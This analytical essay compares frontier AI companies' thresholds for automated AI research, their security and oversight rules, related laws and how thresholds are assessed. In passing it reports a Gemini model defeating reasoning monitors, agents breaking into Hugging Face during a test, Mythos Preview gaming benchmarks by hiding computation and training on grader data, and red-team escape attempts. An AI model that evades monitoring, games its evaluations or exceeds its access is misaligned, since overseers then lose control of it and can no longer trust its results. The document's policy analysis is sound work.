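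Neither consideration helps much with a model that can do AI research, because a thief could use it to build models with abilities the stolen one lacked. The company thinks its automation threshold marks a point where an actor with enough computing power could soon have capabilities far beyond those in its other thresholds. This could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving and perhaps superhuman systems. Since version 3.0, the company has said that the actor might be an AI system. Securing the weights also makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

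Google DeepMind goes no higher than SL3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to depend on workflows that someone who stole the weights would not get. At Google, these might include internal code, experiment records, scheduling software and other models that check results. It concludes that this is a reason against security measures that would greatly slow innovation.

That is a reasonable argument against treating the model as the whole research operation, but a thief could use a good research model to help rebuild the missing tools, and a state with an advanced AI industry could fit the model into its existing workflows.

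Google DeepMind doesn't explain why the same reasoning doesn't lower the recommendation for automation, where research would also depend on tools and workflows. The most likely explanation is that a model able to replace any research team could build those itself, so the weights alone would be worth much more.

The company also says the recommendation will be effective only if the whole industry adopts SL4. If several developers had such a model, a thief would probably target the one with the weakest protection. Google DeepMind therefore allows itself to use weaker security than recommended, for instance if it at least matches what others apply to similar models. Each developer could use that reasoning to justify waiting for the others.

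Google DeepMind also allows lower security when it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. For a model at the automation threshold, this is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument, because an open release would give anyone with enough chips, including would-be thieves, the access that the company says could be catastrophic.

### Misalignment and the stealth threshold

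Versions 2.0 and 3.0 dealt with misaligned AI in a separate, exploratory section, with two levels based on a model's ability to work out how to pursue a goal. At the lower level, the company could not rule out that a model without additional safeguards would significantly undermine human control. At the higher level, it could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning. In version 3.0 these levels were only illustrations, and the company attached no rules to them for deciding whether a model was safe enough.

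In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment and AI research into one category. The two overlap in practice, since a model that does AI research may have access to the code and data that shape its successors. But research ability is different from the ability to avoid detection, and the company kept part of that distinction by turning the lower of the two old levels into a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" threshold.

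Situational awareness here means a model can discover and use relevant facts about where it is running, such as which of its actions people will review. Stealth means it can get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

This is a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for risks that are significant but not severe. Once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from the model's use inside Google. If that risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies needed to cause the harm.

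The change made the threshold binding, which is an improvement. But Google DeepMind also moved the threshold from a class for severe harm to one for lesser harm, while leaving its definition almost unchanged. It did not explain why significantly undermining human control no longer counts as severe.

It also dropped the higher level, for models that can evade monitoring. Under version 3.1, such a model would need a safety case, a structured argument that the company has made the risk acceptable, only if it also reached a CCL. This gap already matters for Gemini 4 Argon. Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the stealth threshold, and Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, although this makes it worse at hard tasks.

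### What needs approval

In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its deployment rules for research models to cover large-scale use inside the company as well as public releases. Flynn and colleagues explain that internal use can also be dangerous once a model is good enough at AI research. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". This is a better criterion because a few copies of a model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarise documents.

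Before Google DeepMind releases a model at either research threshold externally, or puts it to a high-risk internal use, it must make a safety case and judge the deployment safeguards adequate. These safeguards may include restricting what the model can access, monitoring and auditing it, and training it to behave as intended. The company does not require any of this for "further development", but it must judge that the model's weights are secure enough whether it is developing the model or deploying it.

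This exemption does not cover high-risk internal use, and Google DeepMind gives automating AI research as an example of such use. The company could therefore keep training a model that had reached the automation threshold, but it would need approval before using that model to automate the development of the next one.

Even so, the exemption assumes that a model is fairly safe until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and such a test might count as development under Google's rules. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of Google's framework listed pausing further development as a possible response when safeguards were not ready, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that option.

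A model can reach the acceleration threshold only after people have used the model to speed up research, so the threshold cannot make the company prepare a safety case before that use begins. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by setting alert thresholds slightly below each CCL. Reaching an alert threshold prompts the company to plan a response. The stealth threshold might also apply earlier. But if the acceleration built up gradually across many teams, much of the risky use could happen before anyone asked for a safety case.

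### Criticisms of version 3.1

A GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement, mainly because tracked levels prompt action before a risk becomes severe. But the researcher calls the definition of the stealth threshold "notably vague" and finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

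Google DeepMind defines situational awareness and stealth, but it does not say what counts as basic oversight or as significantly undermining control, and it names no test. However, the words "cannot rule out" make the threshold more cautious, because a company with poor tests should treat the threshold as reached sooner. This only works if the company is honest about how little its tests can show.

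The researcher also objects that the company promises little outside scrutiny. It involves external experts "as needed" but doesn't say when, in what role or with what information. Google DeepMind does aim to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it doesn't commit to doing so, and it decides whether those conditions are met.

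The researcher notes that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree. The new governance section is a single paragraph that mentions clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't describe them. The criticism could have gone further, because the company used to be more specific. In version 2.0 it named three internal councils that might approve its response plans, whereas in version 3.1 it refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

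According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which relays reporting by Quartz, Google planned to move 90 people who assess its models' risks out of Google DeepMind in early September and into a division that handles lobbying and public policy. Several of them feared losing independence and access to the developers, but Helen King, who leads the team, said its work and access would not change. The article lists weapons risks and the psychological effects of chatbots among the team's subjects but doesn't mention automated research, so the move's effect on these thresholds is uncertain.

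The researcher adds briefly that the company could justify its choice of thresholds better. For AI research, this is probably the most important criticism. Google DeepMind explains why it recommends SL3 and SL4, but not why danger begins at a substantial acceleration or at the replacement of any team. In version 3.1, it removed the paragraph giving its three reasons for concern about research ability and kept only the general statement about misalignment, misuse and structural risks.

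Google has partly met another of the researcher's requests, for a fuller account of the overall risk from its models. It published a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, with new assessments of how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind and of the risk of losing control of AI. Version 3.1 does not require Google to publish such assessments again. Mowshowitz complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything", though he thinks the practical decisions of all three companies have seemed reasonable so far.

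## Where do the companies' accounts differ?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could disagree about whether the same research programme had become dangerous. The table compares the current versions of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Threats to international security, sudden changes in the balance of power, and the rapid arrival of other dangers | New risks that emerge faster than oversight can find them, including loss of human control | Misalignment, misuse and structural risks, as society becomes less able to manage AI |
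| What the threshold measures | Ability to replace all researchers, or observed or expected progress | High: effect on researchers' work. Critical: ability, or observed progress | Acceleration: use and observed progress. Automation: ability |
| Baseline | The expected pace without significant help from AI, and the fastest past pace without it | Researchers' work and the pace of progress in 2024 | Acceleration: "historical rates". Automation: Google's own research teams |
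| Cost condition | Replacement at no more than five times the cost | None | Automation at about the same total cost |
| Effect on development | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | High: none. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None if the weights are secure enough, but release and high-risk internal use need a safety case |

The companies could classify the same system differently because of their cost conditions alone. A system that could replace a $100 million research department for $300 million a year would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI would count a superhuman researcher whatever it cost.

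The companies also differ over whether to stop when others carry on. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a similar argument, and would wait until it had matched them.

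Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its pause on releasing new advanced models in November 2026 suggests it meant this. OpenAI's halt does not depend on who is ahead, although the company can lower its safeguards in some cases when a rival has weaker ones. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also complains about the disadvantages of acting alone, writing that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

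### One speed-up under three frameworks

Suppose a company's effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and grew at that rate in 2024. The company then gives its researchers many AI agents. People still choose the research questions and direct the agents, which write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. Effective compute now grows 30-fold a year. The company's computing power still grows threefold, so everything else contributes a factor of 10 instead of 3.

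Growth compounds, so the fair comparison is between logarithms. The ratio ln 30 / ln 9 is about 1.55, so the company makes a little over a year and a half of normal progress in one year, even though 30 is more than three times 9. Progress from everything except computing power is about 2.1 times as fast as before (ln 10 / ln 3).

Based on its past results, the company would need 81-fold growth to meet Anthropic's acceleration test. Arguing that progress would have slowed without the agents would not be enough, because the company must also double its fastest past pace. That pace was at least ninefold growth, and doubling it means growing ninefold twice in the same time.

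However, Anthropic's test also covers expected progress. If the company thought its pace would rise by the same proportion again next year, it would expect growth of about 190-fold and could immediately declare the threshold met. Two companies with identical records could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one was more optimistic about its next model.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company would have to estimate how much the agents help its researchers. The agents probably help at least as much as the capable assistant OpenAI describes at High, since algorithms improve twice as fast. The Critical threshold is much further away, since five times the 2024 pace would mean roughly 59,000-fold growth in a year (9^5). An improvement that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take about 13 weeks in this example, compared with four weeks in OpenAI's illustration.

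Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is the hardest to apply. The company has used the agents, and progress is faster as a result, but it is unclear whether 1.55 times the old pace is "substantially" faster. The doubling that Google DeepMind gave as an example in 2025 suggests that it isn't, though in ordinary English a 55% increase probably is substantial.

| Threshold | Result in this example | What the wording leaves open |
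|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Probably not met | Whether the agents need human direction, or the company merely prefers to direct them |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Not met on past results | How much progress the company expects from its next models |
| OpenAI, High | Probably met | How much an assistant would contribute, and whether every researcher has to benefit |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not met on speed | Whether the agents are superhuman research scientists, for which OpenAI gives no test |
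| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Arguably met | What "substantially" and "historical rates" mean, and whether progress across the industry counts |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Probably not met | Whether replacing one team is enough |

The consequences differ too. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would need security that meets the High standard. Under Google DeepMind's, reaching the acceleration threshold would bring a recommendation for SL3 security, and the company would need a safety case before releasing the agents or using them internally in high-risk ways. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would require nothing new. Google DeepMind's threshold, the vaguest of the three, could therefore lead to the heaviest requirements.

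Anthropic would still have other reasons to examine the agents. Its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings might apply, because the agents have extensive access and people rely on them. Its Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but that rule would not clearly apply to the agents in the example because they take direction from people.

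### A harm or a multiplier of other harms

The companies disagree about whether faster AI research creates new dangers or mainly makes familiar ones worse. If it creates new dangers, a company would still need a threshold for AI research even if it had perfect safeguards against biological weapons, cyberattacks and every other misuse it tracks. If it mainly worsens familiar ones, the company might not need that threshold.

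Amazon explains the danger of automated AI research mainly through enhanced weapons and hacking methods, so it would have little reason to keep a threshold for such research if those risks were removed. Magic has a similar view and worries about the "unsafe proliferation or enhancement of other dangerous AI capabilities". Anthropic and OpenAI would still need their thresholds, because a country could still upset the balance of power and people could still lose control of an AI system. Google DeepMind calls research ability a risk factor, which sounds like Amazon's view, but it also names misalignment and structural risks, which would remain.

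Acceleration multiplies other harms only to the extent that it makes each new generation of models less safe, so speed alone doesn't support the multiplier view. Suppose each generation carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Ten generations then carry a total risk of about 1%, whether they take ten years or five. Doubling the pace doubles the risk per year but only brings the same total risk forward. If the rush leaves less time for testing and raises the chance to 0.3% per generation, the total rises to about 3%.

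A company that held this view could test for the other harms more often. In every area of risk, Google DeepMind may run its early warning tests more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is too small. This would make a separate threshold for AI research less important, provided that the tests could keep up with progress.

The multiplier view is easier to defend than a claim about new dangers, but it justifies less. It could not explain why Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for automated research than for biological and cyber risks. The company bases that recommendation on the prospect of models with abilities far beyond its other thresholds.

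### The thief, the model or the pace

Google DeepMind sets its research thresholds mostly because of what someone could do with a stolen model, while OpenAI sets its own because of how fast automated research could move. Anthropic's concern has changed over time, and its safeguards now address both theft and misaligned models. A company could address one of these dangers and leave the others untouched. Even perfect security, for example, would not give people more time to check the research.

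Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it treats its own progress as evidence of what its models can do for research. If that expectation is right, a thief would be unlikely to get much more out of a stolen model than the company does, and its concern about theft would apply mainly to a rival or state that did similar research with fewer precautions. That supports strong protection against well-resourced attackers but gives less reason to worry about small groups.

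OpenAI's written threshold and its recent practice emphasise different dangers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These precautions treat the model as a possible adversary, however fast research is moving. They followed the Hugging Face incident, which involved cyberattacks rather than automated AI research.

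The companies differ partly in where they record a concern. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have separate thresholds for models that might undermine human control, while OpenAI lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a topic for further research. The three companies' concerns may be more alike than their thresholds for AI research suggest.

### Forecasts and observed effects

Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires the acceleration to have already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on what it expects. Waiting for results has advantages, because a model that does well on research tasks may barely speed up progress, and a company can more easily justify costly safeguards with results than with a forecast.

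The drawback of waiting for results is that progress continues in the meantime. If the company in the example correctly expected its growth to rise from 30-fold to 190-fold, it could act at the end of the first year. If it waited until its results showed a full year of doubled progress, it would act a year later, after another 2.4 years' worth of normal progress. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds could shorten this delay.

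Part of the difference may come from what happens after a company crosses a threshold. OpenAI's speed test can lead to a halt in development, so a false alarm could stop work needlessly, and the company asks for several months of evidence. Anthropic's threshold leads mainly to security projects, monitoring and disclosure, unless one of its commitments about competitors applies, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms. A company would find it harder to act on a forecast if doing so automatically stopped its work.

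### Other developers' thresholds

In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded thresholds for AI research in six of the twelve frameworks it compared, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Magic. Some of these policies may have changed since.

Amazon's threshold requires full automation of the "research, development, and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risk". The agents in the invented example would not meet this threshold because people still direct the research.

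The last part of Amazon's definition can be read in two ways. On a broad reading, it excludes little, because almost any sufficiently capable general model might pose severe risk. On a narrower reading, it covers only research that leads towards weapons or cyberattacks. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* gives some support to the narrower reading. Amazon tested whether Nova Premier could produce research strategies that might speed up its own development, but paid particular attention to machine learning research relevant to weapons and hacking. Amazon concluded that the model was below the threshold, and METR reviewed the results.

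A threshold limited to harmful research could miss the indirect danger. A model that improves training methods for an ordinary assistant may hasten a dangerous successor as much as one that works on hacking tools, because both kinds of work use largely the same methods.

Microsoft covers AI research under "advanced autonomy". A model reaches the High level if it can complete general tasks that would take a person several days, or do most coding tasks as well as an expert. The agents in the example might well qualify. To reach the Critical level, a model must be able to fully automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs" and greatly accelerate it. Microsoft requires both automation and acceleration, whereas Anthropic requires only one. Microsoft also has the strictest cost condition, since a model that did the work of a research department for the same price would not reach the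 Critical level.

Magic's threshold resembles Anthropic's from 2024. A model reaches it by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute or by effectively replacing high-level machine learning researchers.

The remaining six companies, including Meta, had no such threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, listed biological and cyber threats, and Cohere focused on malicious use and harmful outputs. NVIDIA considered a model's autonomy when assigning a risk category but did not name automated AI research as a risk. The South Korean company Naver covered loss of control in general.

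xAI also covered loss of control, but measured it partly through honesty. It would deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of the cases in a benchmark called MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A model could pass while doing most of xAI's research and still lying in 40% of those cases. The lack of a research threshold matters more at xAI and Meta, which compete to build the most capable models, than at a company that does not.

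### Can the law cover an indirect harm?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It leaves them to decide whether automated AI research is one of those abilities. The deaths or property damage must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does something on a short list:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
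- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Automated research is not on the list, but the definition can probably still cover it. Suppose a company uses one model to design a second, and the second helps a terrorist make a pathogen that kills 60 people. The law applies to a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will materially contribute to such deaths. The incident must involve "a frontier model", but the wording does not require it to be the same model the company used. The company's use of the first model could therefore count.

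The company could reply that the risk was not foreseeable when the first model was only writing training code, or that its contribution was too small to be material. Both arguments are weaker when the company's own framework describes such a chain of events. The word "storage" suggests that the definition could cover stolen weights, if poor protection contributed to the harm.

The definition fits other routes badly. A country that used automated research to gain a decisive lead might never cause a single incident of the kind on the list. A gradual failure of many institutions to keep up with AI would also fall outside the definition. Anthropic's policy is broader because it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as an example. The company handles California's definition in separate documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*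 sets a much higher bar for severe harm than the law does. It starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the 60 deaths in the example would not meet it.

SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their own models, where most automated research happens. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law does not define how much automation is too much or require a company to stop at any particular level.

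New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different definition. It covered "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer's use, storage or release of a model had to cause or materially enable the harm, so internal use could count. But the harm had to come through a weapon or through the model's own conduct. If another person inflicted it, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, and that person's conduct had to be foreseeable and preventable. These conditions would have been difficult to show across a long chain of successor models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so similar questions about indirect harm probably arise in both states.

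The European Union's code of practice covers indirect harm more easily. It counts self-improvement among the causes of loss of control, which it defines as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require a death or a single incident, so a company that signs the code has to consider automated research even if it cannot say who would suffer harm. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among capabilities that may be a source of systemic risk.

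The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. It mainly applies to models that companies place on the European market. Its recitals exempt some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but add that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. The Act therefore might not clearly cover a model that did research inside a company for a year before its release.

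Companies that sign the code must also define measurable risk tiers based on their models' capabilities, although they may add other measures. Google DeepMind's automation threshold fits this requirement better than its acceleration threshold. At least one tier must also be one the model has not yet reached. Anthropic declared its only threshold for automated research met in November 2026, so it would need another tier, either in its policy or in its separate legal compliance documents.

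## How do companies judge whether a threshold is reached?

No single test can show whether a model could replace a company's researchers, or whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Companies therefore combine research benchmarks, staff surveys, productivity measurements, trends in overall ability, and the rate at which their models have improved. Anthropic used all of these in 2026, and each had serious gaps.

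### Benchmarks that models outgrew

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. One team tested the model and wrote a report, another team criticised the report, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic explained the result in the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.

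Anthropic had built two sets of research tasks for this purpose. In one, a model had to improve machine learning code, and the company estimated how many hours an expert would need to reach a given score. The other contained scaled-down versions of projects that its researchers had worked on. A model that failed these tasks could not do a junior researcher's job, but a model that passed might also be unable to do it, because the job, unlike the tasks, is long and loosely defined.

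| Task | Passing score | Expert time this represents | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 300x | 40 hours | 190x | 399x |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4x | 4–8 hours | 34x | 52x |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% | 40 hours | 66% | 77% |
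| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | not given | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests in the two sets, so Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer helped show that a model was below the threshold. By April, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it reported the scores only to compare models.

The scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the low-level program run 427 times faster, which was more than twice its usual speedup and well past the 40-hour mark. A company that tests a model with ordinary tools may therefore underestimate what it will do a few months later with better tools.

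Cheating can inflate scores. Mythos Preview used two tricks that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check all the top scores.

Anthropic also admitted that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that evaluated Opus 4.6. It thought the danger was small because it had found no sign of coherent, dangerous goals in the model. But it expects that teams under pressure may accept code they do not fully understand, which would give a misaligned model a chance to influence the results of its own evaluation.

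### Asking the staff

Because the benchmarks were no longer useful, Anthropic based its February decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, who know a model best but whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from a wider range of jobs.

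Eleven respondents thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, while others had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

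Anthropic staff thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job. With some help, it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. But it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

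Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as if the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The other safeguard required at that threshold, ASL-3 security, was already in place, so the uncertainty about whether the model had crossed it made little practical difference in this case.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results could not distinguish respondents who saw a 45% chance from those who saw none.

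The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Respondents were told on the form that it was a main input into the threshold decision, and were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was more concerned about calibration, because its own experiments had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

METR considered the follow-up a minor problem and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone. But because Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have had a harder threshold in mind than the real one, and Anthropic didn't check. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without a clear answer.

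METR based its own conclusion largely on other evidence, including its tests of the model and the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are good evidence, but a company doesn't have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to narrow that right in future.

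### Mythos Preview and the judgement of one officer

By April 2026 Anthropic had replaced AI R&D-4 with its current threshold, which is reached if models could replace all of the company's researchers or have helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but it did not talk to them this time.

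Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had given a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave one about a considerably more capable model. With so few people, the similarity could be chance. Staff may also raise their idea of what a junior researcher does as models get better, in which case a survey like this would keep producing similar results while the models improved.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because its staff used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders, because the model does very well on the kind of task that works as a formal test.

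To give some idea of what the officer had seen, the company described several failures:

- A user asked for a tutorial on computer hardware and twice asked the model to check its facts. The user still found errors afterwards, including a function that the model had invented.
- Asked whether a piece of code was necessary, the model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. It could have settled the question at once by running a test, which it did only when the user told it to. The test showed that its first answer, that the code was unnecessary, had been right, but by then the model had dropped it for a wrong one.
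- After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

One would not expect a competent researcher to make these mistakes, and Anthropic says several employees had worked on such problems for months without solving them. But the company chose the examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they do not show how often it fails, and there is no comparison with how often people fail.

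They are also better evidence about replacement than about acceleration. A model that needs constant checking could still speed up research a lot if it is cheap and fast enough. METR had made a similar objection in its review of the February report, pointing out that AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic answered in April that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic acceleration would need either very broad abilities or extreme, specialised ones, and that staff would notice the latter. That is plausible, but it again relies on what staff notice.

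### A bend in the trend

Anthropic introduced a more systematic measure with Mythos Preview. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding its own unpublished benchmarks, and covered about 300 models. The method estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together on one scale, and a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark.

Anthropic then drew one straight line through the scores of its best models up to a certain date and another through the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means ability rose twice as fast after that date. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date Anthropic chose.

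Anthropic did not consider the acceleration half of its threshold met, even though most of that range is above 2. Its reason, in a passage of the system card that the forum user andsoitis quotes, was that the bend came from specific research advances its staff had made without meaningful help from the models then available. It also wrote that early claims of large gains from using Mythos Preview had not held up.

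There were also good statistical reasons for caution. The trend was based on a small number of models. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic warned that using a different reasonable set of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. A single strong model can also make a trend line steeper without starting a new trend. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year, so the model reached its score roughly five months earlier than that trend predicted. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

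### From "not crossed" to the declaration in November

Anthropic judged several later models by comparing them with its other models. In May, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Comparison saves effort and is reasonable for a weaker model, but any error in the judgement of Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5.

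In July, Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration due to AI. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, again rated the risk from automated research as low. The model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers, and its effect on the speed of research was "in line with current trends". METR had also tested the model, and its findings were consistent with this assessment.

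If each model speeds up research by more than the last, a company can reach its threshold even though every new model fits the trend. Fitting the trend is reassuring only if the trend is safe. The company therefore has to consider where the trend leads as well as how the newest model performs.

METR later thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, the same month in which Anthropic cleared Opus 5. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November without relying on observations of its current models, so it did not have to withdraw its earlier judgement that none of them could replace its staff.

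This is the only known case of one of the three companies declaring that a threshold for AI research had been reached. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have declared that any of its AI research thresholds has been met.

### What does "four times as productive" mean?

Companies also measure how much AI helps their staff. In the February survey, estimates of the gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, a doubling, and the mean was 152% because a few people reported very large gains. A month later, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news.

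Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the fourfold figure means. Writing four times as much code is different from finishing projects in a quarter of the time, and neither necessarily produces four times as much value. Redwood still thinks surveys are among the best ways to learn how much AI speeds up work at a company, particularly with models that the public cannot use, provided that the company asks a precise question and publishes it.

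Counts of output look more objective but have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. One reason is that writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer used to spend 40% of the week writing code and now does it eight times as fast, coding takes 5% of the old week. The other 60% is unchanged, so the same work takes 65% as long, and the engineer is about 1.5 times as productive.

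In practice, the work that isn't automated may even grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of it. This also creates a temptation to review less, since that is the easiest way to remove the bottleneck. Doing so would raise measured productivity but reduce oversight.

One of Anthropic's measurements tests research judgement, which staff had found missing in Opus 4.6. It compares the model's choice with a person's at points in research sessions where the person had to decide what to do next. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This suggests that research judgement is not permanently out of reach for AI, but choosing the next step in a project is a much narrower task than deciding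 which project is worth a year of work.

### Leading a quarter of the research without doubling its pace

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. It put the share that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. These claims are compatible because the first is about Claude's share of the research and the second is about how fast the research progresses.

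Suppose that the 26% refers to working time and that Claude does its share instantly and without supervision. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research becomes 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If half of normal progress comes from added computing power, as in the example Anthropic uses for its threshold, the overall pace rises by less than a fifth. To double the overall pace, the half that comes from research would have to advance three times as fast, so Claude would have to remove two-thirds of the working time.

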